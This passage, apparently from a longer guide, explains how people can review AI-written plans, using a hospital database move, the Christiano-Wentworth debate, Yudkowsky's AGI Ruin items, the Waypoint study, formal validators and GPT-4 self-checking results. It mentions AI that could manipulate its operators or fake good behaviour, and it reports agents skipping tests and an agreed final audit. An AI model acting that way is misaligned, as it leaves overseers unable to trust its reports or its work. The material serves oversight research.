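Unlike most claims of absence, the claim that no records were lost or altered can be checked case by case, because a program can go through a list of all the records. But if comparing a record takes as long as copying it, a full comparison adds 40 hours and the plan no longer fits into the weekend. A random sample of 3,000 would take under two minutes and would reveal the one-hour shift in the first record it checked. If one record in a thousand were wrong, the sample would miss the problem only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if a single record had gone missing, the sample would have less than a 0.1% chance of including it, and the hospital has to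 decide whether to accept that risk.

Investigating the last claim would waste effort, because the hospital can delete step 5 and then won't need the claim to be true.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Review only saves work if judging a plan takes less effort than writing one. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that an author has to search a huge space of possible plans, while a judge only has to assess the finished one.

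Mathematics provides the extreme cases of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), by the mathematician John D. Cook, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

Computer scientists distinguish between solving a problem quickly and checking a solution quickly. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check that quickly. Suppose a planner needs to know whether 200 jobs, some of which must wait for others, can all finish on five machines within 56 hours. A timetable that works proves that they can, and a program can check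 it in one pass, but finding it may mean searching through an enormous number of possible orders. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, so that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not to find, though nobody has proved it.

Wentworth thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the belief that P and NP differ supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing among those problems, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim". It doesn't show how many real problems have solutions that are easy to check.

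His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, for instance a program that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check every possible program and correctly report whether it halts.

The comparison is a little unfair, as several of Wentworth's commenters said, because the author chooses which program to write and the checker must be ready for any. One commenter's example seems to me better for plan reviewers. The author multiplies two large primes and claims that the product has exactly two prime factors. A checker who receives only the product would have to factor it, but one who also receives the primes can confirm the claim almost at once. The difficulty of checking depends on the evidence that comes with the number, and a plan analysis should likewise supply evidence that makes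 the plan's claims easy to check.

Christiano replied to the post that if he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't judge, he can send it back and ask for another. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes special instruments, but he can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a reviewer only needs to recognise some good plans and refuse the rest.

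He also argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even if it was hard to find. He accepted that it may be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, since an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to inspect everything. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and suggests having a second model point out possible bugs for people to confirm. The hospital's reviewer may never think of the laboratory, but can confirm a warning about it with a phone call.

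Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognise even when shown them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He also argued that juries are so unreliable that jurors must sometimes fail to follow a lawyer who has correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. Another commenter doubted this, since juries may also be unreliable because jurors misunderstand or ignore the rules.

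Christiano thought the question could be tested. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see whether they stop finding any. In software they can settle disputes by running the code, because anyone who has found a real security hole can exploit it. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found the tricks fairly easy for lay people to see once someone explained them.

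I find Christiano more convincing about flaws that someone has named and Wentworth more convincing about plans in which nobody has named any.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map contained an error that was hard to find but quick to confirm. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which its method failed.

The reply that reviewers can send things back has a similar limit. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's later account of the disagreement, distinguishes reviewers who are unsure about an output from reviewers who are sure and wrong. Unsure reviewers can reject the output or ask for an explanation, but those who are wrongly sure have no reason to do either. Most people who approved the hospital plan would be wrongly sure.

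In the same post, Wentworth argues that buyers often don't know what to pay attention to. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. He also imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part. When it fails at launch, a worker who made one component still can't tell whether that component was to blame. Still, someone who buys a mediocre fridge is better off than someone who tries to build one. Checking can be much easier than producing and yet not be good enough for a permanent deletion.

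Imperfect checking is still useful. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge who picks the best of 4,096 candidates using scores that correlate only 0.5 with true quality. The judge achieved 50.2% of the improvement a perfect judge would have. This figure assumes that the judge's errors are random and that no author has learned to exploit them. It is also an average, so any one chosen plan could still end with a deletion.

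### Yudkowsky's case that some plans are beyond checking

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim than Wentworth. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, argues in items 28 to 30 that people cannot check the plans that would matter most.

The premise of item 28 is that the AI is smarter than people in the domain where it is working. People can't foresee what it will propose, because it considers options they don't, and they can't work out all the consequences by thought alone. The trouble with consequences is the serious one for review. Being unable to foresee the proposal does little damage, because the reviewer only has to assess the plan that arrives. Anyone with a computer can check Cook's two primes, for example, even though nobody can find them.

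According to item 29, people can't tell from an AI's output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on a real world that people only partly understand. This is true of plans by human authors too, and it is why the hospital needs a trial copy. Reading a plan is therefore not enough to justify approving it, but testing it can be, unless the test is itself dangerous or the effects are hard to observe.

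Item 30 concerns a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people can't already do this themselves, the AI's plan must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, human checking alone can't make it safe to use.

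The argument's weak point is the move from facts people don't know to facts they can't find out. The AI can state the missing fact as a premise, which people may be able to test separately. If a plan for a bridge depends on an unknown property of some alloy, a laboratory can measure that property before anyone builds the bridge. The argument works only if people cannot establish the fact in time, or cannot understand it well enough to see what follows from it.

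Yudkowsky also requires the reviewer to understand all of a plan's effects. That means showing that the plan has no other effects anywhere in the world, which no reviewer has ever done for a human plan either. He would answer that an ordinary author isn't trying to hide anything, and he adds that nobody could give such a guarantee about an equally clever person who was trying to fool them.

In item 36, people in the thirteenth century see the correct design of an air conditioner but can't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. Yudkowsky's main concern here is the human mind, which people also understand poorly. A superintelligent AI might influence its operators in ways they couldn't recognise even if they saw the strategy, so reading the plan could itself be a risk for a reviewer.

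The air conditioner also shows that some kinds of claim are easier to check than others. Given a working machine and electricity, a thirteenth-century reviewer could confirm the prediction by standing in front of the machine. The claim that it would do no harm elsewhere is much harder to check. Engineers who understood air conditioners well filled them with chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists worked out, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

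*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight alignment researchers at Google DeepMind on the list. Items 28 and 36 were among those with the most agreement, and item 30 was among the most controversial. One researcher rejected item 30 because checking an output is easier than producing it, and another because of the idea of a pivotal act. On item 29, one suggested that people might evaluate the reasoning behind an output when they can't evaluate its consequences directly. That could help with honest mistakes, but only if people can follow and test the reasoning.

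### Which plans the argument covers

Yudkowsky's argument applies to a plan that relies on facts the reviewers can't establish themselves, has important effects they can't safely test beforehand, and could do damage they can't undo. It is strongest if the planner may also be trying to deceive them. The hospital plan doesn't fit this description, because the staff already know, or could find out, every fact needed to spot its flaws, and they can make the one irreversible step unnecessary.

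It also leaves alone plans that people can test in small, reversible steps, even if they don't understand why the steps work. The hospital could move one clinic first and compare its appointments for a week before moving the next. But the reviewer has to check whether each step is reversible and for how long. Once a clinic has taken a week of bookings in the new database, switching back loses them unless someone copies them to the old one. Small trials can also miss effects that appear late or only at full scale, as ozone loss did.

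Some plans for making advanced AI safe are much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge how relevant they are. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith expects experimental work to be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, which people may have to evaluate mostly by thinking about it.

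Yudkowsky raised the problem again in a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, asking how anyone could get great suggestions from an AI if they couldn't verify them, since training might teach it to exploit the flaws in their judgement instead. Clymer proposed a chain of AI systems, each building a slightly more capable successor and making sure that it isn't faking good behaviour. He argued that people at the start of the chain would have good reason to trust the system at the end, even though they couldn't control it. This may or may not work, but people would be trusting the AI that wrote the plan instead of checking the plan itself.

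## Write acceptance criteria the plan must meet

A model that writes a plan can also write a description and an analysis of it, and a reviewer can make these documents conditions for approval. This gives much assurance that the plan is sound only if the reviewer requires that the analysis's claims hold up when checked. Requiring only that an analysis exist, or accepting the plan because the analysis is convincing, does not give much assurance.

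### Three ways to use an analysis

It is easy to check that a plan includes a required analysis. A reviewer can see within seconds whether it has a section on risks, and a program can reject plans without one. The analysis also gives people something to disagree with. If the hospital had required a list of every system that writes to the old database, the agent might have asked someone for it, and a colleague from the laboratory could have corrected even an incomplete list. But a model can always fill a section with text that meets the requirement and helps nobody, such as "The copy may take longer than expected, so staff should monitor progress."

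Long analyses also used to show that somebody had made an effort. Felder and colleagues recall that earlier software for recording the reasons behind designs often failed because one person did the writing and later readers got the benefit. Models remove most of that work, so reviewers can have as much analysis as they want, but four pages on rejected alternatives no longer show that anyone spent much time considering them.

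If the claims have to survive checking, the reviewer gets evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model. Suppose the analysis gives the copying speed as 100,000 records an hour and cites a trial run. The reviewer can read the trial's log or repeat the trial. Checking takes time, and it covers only the claims in the analysis, which can all be true without mentioning the laboratory. An author who picks the claims could also pick ones that are easy to confirm. So the reviewer should decide beforehand which questions the analysis has to answer, such as what else writes to the old database and how the author knows.

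A model can write a good case for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. Accepting a plan because its analysis is convincing is therefore risky, although it is quick and sometimes a reviewer has nothing else to go on. Felder and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sources could help people judge when to rely on a recommendation. Given a choice between a longer argument and a link to the database's list of accounts, a reviewer should ask for the link.

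### What the criteria have to cover

A plan can reach its goal and still be unacceptable. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that people settle four matters before an agent acts: what the task means, which evidence counts, which methods the agent may use, and who has the authority to approve the result. Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The new flight must arrive before the meeting starts. The agent must use airline data less than 15 minutes old and the current travel policy, so even an excellent flight chosen under last year's policy would fail. If the agent tries to refer the decision to a person and the attempt fails, it must release any fare it has put on hold. It may act alone only for a domestic flight in the same cabin, within a set limit on extra cost.

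The paper offers this as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test whether it improves decisions. The proposal does identify a gap in the hospital's plan, because all five steps could run perfectly and the hospital could still have destroyed records without approval from anyone with the authority to give it.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that an organisation may permit two steps separately but forbid the combination. A company might let one person both draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. The hospital could likewise let agents write the copying software and the comparison, but require a different agent for each.

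### The parts of a reviewable plan

Felder and colleagues designed a fixed plan format for their plan-review tool, Waypoint. The format is meant for software plans, but most of it would suit other plans.

A Waypoint plan opens with the expected result and a list of exclusions. The hospital's plan might read, "Moves the appointments and switches the clinics over. Excludes all systems other than clinic booking." Someone from the laboratory would object to that at once. An exclusion can also drop the difficult part of a job, so the reviewer should ask what will happen to each excluded item over the weekend.

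Next the plan lists the code, documents and outside systems that the agent inspected, and those it couldn't reach. If the hospital's plan showed that the agent had not seen other teams' documents, a reviewer would know that any claims about how those teams' systems behave were unsupported. But an agent can list only sources it knows about, so the laboratory's document might be missing from both lists. The reviewer can at least compare the list of inspected sources with the agent's log.

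The plan must label each important premise by its evidence: the agent observed it in the project's files, took it from a named outside source, plans to test it during the work, or merely asserts it. If the project's files don't support a premise, the plan must point to a later test or state what happens if the premise is false. Under that rule, the hospital's plan would have to include an entry like this, which would deter most people from approving a deletion: "Nothing else writes to the old database. Unsupported. If false, the new database will hold outdated records."

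The labels have two weaknesses. The model writes them itself, so it may cite a file that doesn't support its claim, though a reviewer can usually find out by opening the file. The other weakness is that a test planned for during the work may come too late to help. The hospital can still stop if it learns the copying speed on Friday night, but by Sunday evening it may have deleted a database before finding out that it needed it.

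The plan has a separate entry for each decision, with the chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent can flag decisions that depart from the request, the existing code or common practice, and decisions that affect something sensitive, such as a security boundary. The entry for step 5 might show that the agent chose to delete the old database to save storage and rejected keeping it for a month. A manager with no technical knowledge could overrule that decision. But a model can list only weak alternatives that make its choice look good, so a reviewer should think of the best alternative and check whether the plan mentions it.

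Each stage ends with checks that either pass or fail. If a program can decide a check, the plan names the command to run and the expected result. Checks that only a person can decide, such as "A receptionist at each clinic can find Monday's appointments," are marked that way, and the agent may not tick them off. Material that only the agent needs, such as exact edits and commands, goes into collapsed sections.

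After finishing the draft, the agent rereads it for premises it used but did not state. The reviewer can reject any premise or decision, and the tool treats the rest as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this over asking reviewers to confirm every item because they expected people to start confirming without reading.

### From counting records to comparing them

The hospital's plan already has a pass-or-fail check in step 3, but it only counts records. A stronger criterion would be:

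> Before step 4, a program compares every field of every record in the two databases. Step 4 may start only if each old record has exactly one counterpart in the new database, the new database has no other records, and no field differs.

This would catch the one-hour shift, a lost record masked by a duplicate, and any record the laboratory changed after the copy.

The comparison has to fit into the weekend. Dropping the count frees 1 hour, and the plan has 13 to spare, so the program has at most 14 hours for 4 million records. It would need to compare about 286,000 an hour, nearly three times the copying speed. The program could save time by having each database compute a fingerprint of every record, a short code that almost certainly changes if any field changes, and comparing only the codes. It could also check each batch of records while the next one copies. Checking during the copy is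 safe only if the hospital first stops all other systems from writing to the old database, since otherwise the laboratory could change a record after its batch had passed. Only a trial can show whether these methods are fast enough.

The two databases may also store dates differently, so the program has to convert them to a common form before comparing them. If it uses the copying software's conversion routine, and that routine causes the one-hour shift, both sides will be wrong in the same way and the check will pass. This is a good reason to have someone else write the comparison and to have a receptionist look up a few known appointments.

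The hospital should also test the checking program. In a trial copy, someone can move one appointment by an hour, remove another, and duplicate a third. If the program doesn't report all three changes, the hospital shouldn't rely on it.

Even if the comparison finds no differences, it doesn't justify deleting the old database, because a copy that was correct on Sunday afternoon can be damaged that evening. The hospital still needs the rule that staff can restore the old database within two hours.

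### How developers reviewed structured plans

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners for 30 to 45 minutes each. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or passing through the review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but inspected the code line by line. Another read at most a page, and reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during a later release. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

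That is reasonable if someone inspects the result. But one interviewee relied mainly on the plan review and barely reviewed the finished code, because the plan had already shown what would be in it. Another said that answering repeated confirmation requests had become a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Some of the trouble was practical. One interviewee's plan contained several numbered lists that each started at 1, so a comment about "item 3" was ambiguous. Another interviewee had to search through hundreds of lines in a terminal. Waypoint lets the reviewer attach a comment to the sentence it concerns.

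The researchers then compared Waypoint with ordinary plan modes. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them had worked on. One feature let users recover deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange bookmarks within a list. Half the developers worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. Each used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's own plan mode for the other, in varying order. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan, and the researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans without further help.

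From the first draft to acceptance, the process took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary modes, including the time the agents spent revising. Fourteen of the sixteen took longer with Waypoint. They didn't send plans back more often, since each condition had 21 rounds of revision, but they asked for more and for different things:

| What the developers' comments concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
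|---|---|---|
| Tests, pass-or-fail checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent should work | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

In the ordinary modes, developers used more of their comments to make the plan readable. Waypoint's format had already done much of that, and it gave developers a visible list of checks to add to. The accepted plans reflected 73 of the 83 Waypoint comments and 38 of the 54 from the ordinary modes. Most of the rest were questions that the agent answered without changing the plan, or instructions about the session. Only two requests, both made in ordinary plan mode, were missing from the plan. Seven of the 32 sessions contained no comment that the researchers could code,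 so a better format didn't make everyone review.

On a five-point scale, the developers rated their control at 4.13 with Waypoint, compared with 3.25 with the ordinary modes, and their ability to judge the plan's assumptions at 3.81, compared with 3.13. They also found the Waypoint plans more complete and more likely to include points they had missed. Ratings of the plans' correctness and of the workload didn't differ significantly. Fourteen of sixteen said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

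Developers' willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes rose from 3.38 to 3.88, and their trust in the tool rose from 3.25 to 3.81. But their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood the plan they had just accepted. Even so, when asked to compare the tools directly, 15 of 16 said Waypoint had given them the better understanding.

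The quiz had only three questions, which developers answered from memory, and two were about Karakeep's code, not the plan. With sixteen people, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the study gives no evidence that the extra willingness came from better understanding. The researchers also planted no flaws in the plans, so the study can't show whether the willingness was justified or whether Waypoint lowered the miss rate, the share of flawed plans that a reviewer accepts.

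The clearest difference appeared after approval. The researchers tracked 51 developer requests that had been included in the plans. The agents carried out 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from plans made in ordinary plan mode. In six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode, the agents skipped tests, final checks or stepwise delivery. One of those plans included a final audit of the result against every requirement, as the developer had asked, but the agent finished without doing it. In the seventh case, the plan included a shared piece of code to avoid changing 83 places one by one, but the agent routed only one of them through it.

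The two Waypoint failures were a missing interface for restoring bookmarks and a method of sorting lists that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

These counts come from 13 developers, and the two sets of requests differed in size and content. Waypoint also told the agent to work through the checks and attach evidence to each, so those instructions may explain the result more than the plan's format does. A reviewer's request for a test is more likely to have an effect if the agent has to record the outcome.

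All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents built with no plan. But those tests left out a lot, and one implementation in ordinary plan mode passed them all even though the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile changes and the code failed an automatic type check. Waypoint's implementations added an average of 7.6 new tests, compared with 3.3, and broke no existing tests, while two of the others each broke one. Waypoint's implementations also took longer and cost more, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29.

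The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 checks in total. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence. The other 49 needed a person to decide them, and they remained undecided because no one was present. An organisation that adopts such a format has to give someone time to decide these checks.

### Explanations that correct the reviewer's picture

Waypoint's developers could follow the plans and comment on them, but it is hard to say what a good explanation should have added to their understanding. AI planning researchers have a precise answer for planners that use an explicit model of the task. Such a model lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

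*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a person whose understanding of the task differs from the planner's. The example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick the block up, tuck, move, and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know that the robot may topple will think tucking is a waste of effort.

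That person doesn't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Learning the first is enough to make the plan look right to them. On this account, an explanation is a set of corrections to what the person believes, and the best explanation is the smallest set that makes the plan look as good as any alternative.

In symbols, let π be the planner's plan, H the person's model of the task, and H′ the same model after some corrections, all taken from the planner's model. C(π, H′) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, or infinity if the plan wouldn't work there, and C*(H′) is the cost of the cheapest plan that would. The explanation is complete if

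C(π, H′) = C*(H′),

and the search looks for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there can be several smallest explanations, and that people don't find them equally useful.

A short explanation can also fail when the person learns more. Suppose the person knows only that moving requires a tucked arm, then correctly learns that it also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the robot's plan now seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define longer explanations that stay valid whatever else the person learns from the planner's model.

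This idea helps with step 5 of the hospital's plan, which deletes the old database. Without the deletion, the move does everything the clinics need and finishes an hour earlier. The deletion can therefore belong to the most efficient plan only if removing the old database is part of the goal. Adding that goal would be the smallest correction to the reviewer's understanding, and a reviewer who never had that goal could remove the step.

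Nobody can compute this correction for a plan from a language model. The method compares the planner's list of facts with the person's, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that both lists are available in the same formal language. A language model has no such list that people can read. A reviewer can ask the model what they would have to believe for step 5 to make sense, but the answer is another rationale, and no comparison guarantees that it is complete.

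Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, propose building a readable model of a planner whose workings cannot be read. People supply the vocabulary by labelling examples. The system learns to recognise each term, then estimates the rules by sampling the planner's behaviour. They illustrate this with a video game in which touching a skull kills the player. A planner that works with pixels does not represent skulls by name, but the readable model could still include the rule that the player may move left only when not next to a skull or when carrying a sword.

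They acknowledge that an inaccurate stand-in could give people false beliefs about both the task and the planner. They also consider the method better suited to explaining why a plan beats an alternative than how the planner arrived at it. A plan reviewer mostly needs the comparison with alternatives. But someone would still have to supply the vocabulary for a hospital, and if that vocabulary didn't include the laboratory, the stand-in's explanations couldn't mention it.

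Even a perfect version would help only if the planner is right, because each correction moves the person towards the planner's model. If that model left out the laboratory, the planner would wrongly tell a reviewer who knew about the laboratory that nothing else writes to the old database. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute a correction, and a reviewer should likewise treat each one as a premise to check.

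### Two legal standards for outputs

Lawmakers have also had to decide what people need in order to judge advice from software they can't see into. Two standards, one American and one European, focus on what the recipient can do with the output.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't binding, and software makers may meet the condition in ways it doesn't describe.

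The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language what their software is for, which patients it suits, which inputs it needs, how they developed it and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and point out anything missing. One example is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines, and indicates whether the medical record lacked any expected information. That last feature is similar to Waypoint's list of sources the agent couldn't reach.

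The guidance lists AI techniques among the approaches that software may use, so it doesn't automatically rule out an opaque model. But the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the logic was applied to the patient. A language model can set out how a patient matches a guideline, and a doctor can check each match, but the doctor can't check whether those matches produced the recommendation.

In the FDA's view, software for critical, urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The makers can still sell such software, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

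Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid, but it doesn't require anyone to explain why the model produced a particular output.

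Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that would assess compliance. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in the areas listed in an annex to the Act. Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies, reports that they apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Commission's text, consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks no changes to Article 14.

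The hospital's database move would probably fall outside both standards, since it isn't advice about a patient and is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the hospital could still borrow from them. If the agent proposed a new plan at three on Sunday morning, with the clinics due to open the next day, the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions would apply to the tired person asked to approve it. The hospital could decide in advance that nobody may approve an irreversible step under those conditions.

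## Check the plan with a program

A program called a validator can apply to every plan the rules that a tired reviewer might forget, such as a hospital's rule against deleting a database without a tested backup. It checks the plan against a formal model of what each action needs and changes, and against a specification that states precisely what the plan must achieve and avoid.

### How a validator works

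Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, describe a simple kind of formal model called STRIPS, which researchers in automated planning have used for decades. It represents a situation as a list of facts, such as "bookings are closed". An action's requirements are called preconditions, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. The validator works through the plan like this:

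1. It takes the starting facts as true and every other fact as false.
2. It looks up the preconditions of the next action. If one of them is false, it rejects the plan and reports the action and the missing fact.
3. Otherwise it updates the list with the action's effects and moves on to the next action.
4. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal and rejects the plan if any part of the goal is unmet.

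In symbols, an action a may run in a situation s only if pre(a) ⊆ s. It leads to the new situation s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true.

A formal version of the hospital's plan could start from a state where the old database exists and the clinics use it. The goal would be a state where the clinics use the new database and the old one no longer exists.

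| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new bookings | Clinics use the old database | Bookings are closed | |
| 2. Copy the records | Bookings are closed; old database exists | New database holds the records | |
| 3. Compare the counts | Old database exists; new database holds the records | Counts match | |
| 4. Switch the clinics | Counts match | Clinics use the new database | Clinics use the old database; bookings are closed |
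| 5. Delete the old database | Clinics use the new database; a tested backup exists | | Old database exists |

The validator accepts steps 1 to 4. Before step 5, the list shows that the old database exists, the new one holds the records, the counts match and the clinics use the new database. No step in the plan creates a tested backup, so the list doesn't include one, and the validator stops and reports that step 5 has an unmet precondition.

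The model could repair the plan by adding an action that backs up the old database and tests the backup once bookings are closed. The validator would then accept it. If the model removed step 5 instead, every remaining action could run, but the validator would reject the plan again because the old database would still exist at the end. For that plan to pass, somebody at the hospital would have to take the deletion out of the goal, which is reasonable because the hospital decides whether to keep the old database.

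### What the formal hospital leaves out

Once the backup is added, the validator accepts the plan, even though it will still lose the laboratory's changes. In the formal model, only the plan's own actions change anything, and the laboratory isn't included. A reviewer could add the starting fact "another system writes to the old database" and make its absence a precondition for copying. The validator would then stop at step 2. But a reviewer who knows enough to add that fact has already found the flaw, so the program helps by checking every later version of the plan for it, including one that arrives on Sunday night.

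Whether the validator catches the weak check in step 3 depends on how someone describes that check. If the model lists "every record matches" as a condition for the switch, the validator stops at step 4, because comparing counts doesn't make that fact true. If someone has written the effect of step 3 as "the copy is correct", the plan passes. The validator treats "the copy is correct" only as a label, and replacing it with a different label throughout the model wouldn't change the verdict.

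It also assumes that every action has its listed effects. An action called "test the backup" makes "a tested backup exists" true in the model, even if the real backup is unreadable.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Asking the model to check its own plan would be much less work. Stechly and colleagues tested this with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a mistake, it tried again with its criticism included in the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an ordinary program that was always right about the task judged the answers instead.

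They used three kinds of task, with 100 problems for each row of the table below. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. The STRIPS planning tasks came from Blocksworld, where the plan must rearrange stacks of blocks. A "mystery" version has the same rules but disguises the names of the actions and facts. VAL, a validator from 2004, checked the plans.

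| Share of problems solved | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program checks up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

Except in Blocksworld, GPT-4 did worse after criticising and revising its answers than it did with its first answers, mainly because it rejected correct ones. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so it kept replacing them until the rounds ran out. It passed only 30 of the 500 colourings it judged, and 25 of those were wrong. Its judgements were 72.4% accurate, while rejecting every colouring would have been 76.4% accurate because most of them were wrong.

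The published error counts for GPT-4's judgements in Blocksworld imply an accuracy of about 82%, but the paper reports 71.8%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the share of problems solved.

Feedback from the program that named the first error helped a lot in Blocksworld but hardly at all elsewhere. In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback, only the same prompt again until an answer passed, and it still did far better than with a single attempt. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without a checker, brought almost no improvement. Most of the benefit came from many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one.

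These percentages are not a reliable guide to how a model from late 2026 would do, because GPT-5 has since judged similar planning problems almost perfectly. But the advantage of a correct checking program doesn't depend on the model's generation, because it never rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. VAL also does equally well on both versions of Blocksworld, since it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

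### Let the model propose and the validators decide

Stechly and colleagues recommend a design called LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and others had proposed earlier. A language model suggests a plan and external checkers examine it. If any checker finds a problem, it reports the problem to the model, which tries again. As in Drexler's design, the model can stay opaque, because only the checkers determine whether its plan passes.

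For real tasks, they expect that several partial checkers will each cover some of the criteria, and that a plan will pass only if all of them approve it. The hospital could have one program add up the hours, a second check preconditions, and a third compare each database command with a list of permitted ones. Their approval would be no evidence about the laboratory unless one of them could detect it.

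Repeated attempts also make gaps in the checking more serious. Suppose only 10% of a model's plans are sound, and the checkers pass every sound plan and 5% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they pass 100 sound ones and 45 flawed ones, so 31% of the accepted plans are flawed. If 90% of the model's plans were sound, the same checkers would pass 900 sound plans and 5 flawed ones, so fewer than 1% would be flawed. A reviewer should therefore ask how many drafts the checkers rejected, and look more closely at a plan that passed on the twentieth attempt than at one that passed on the first.

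### Having a model write the formal version

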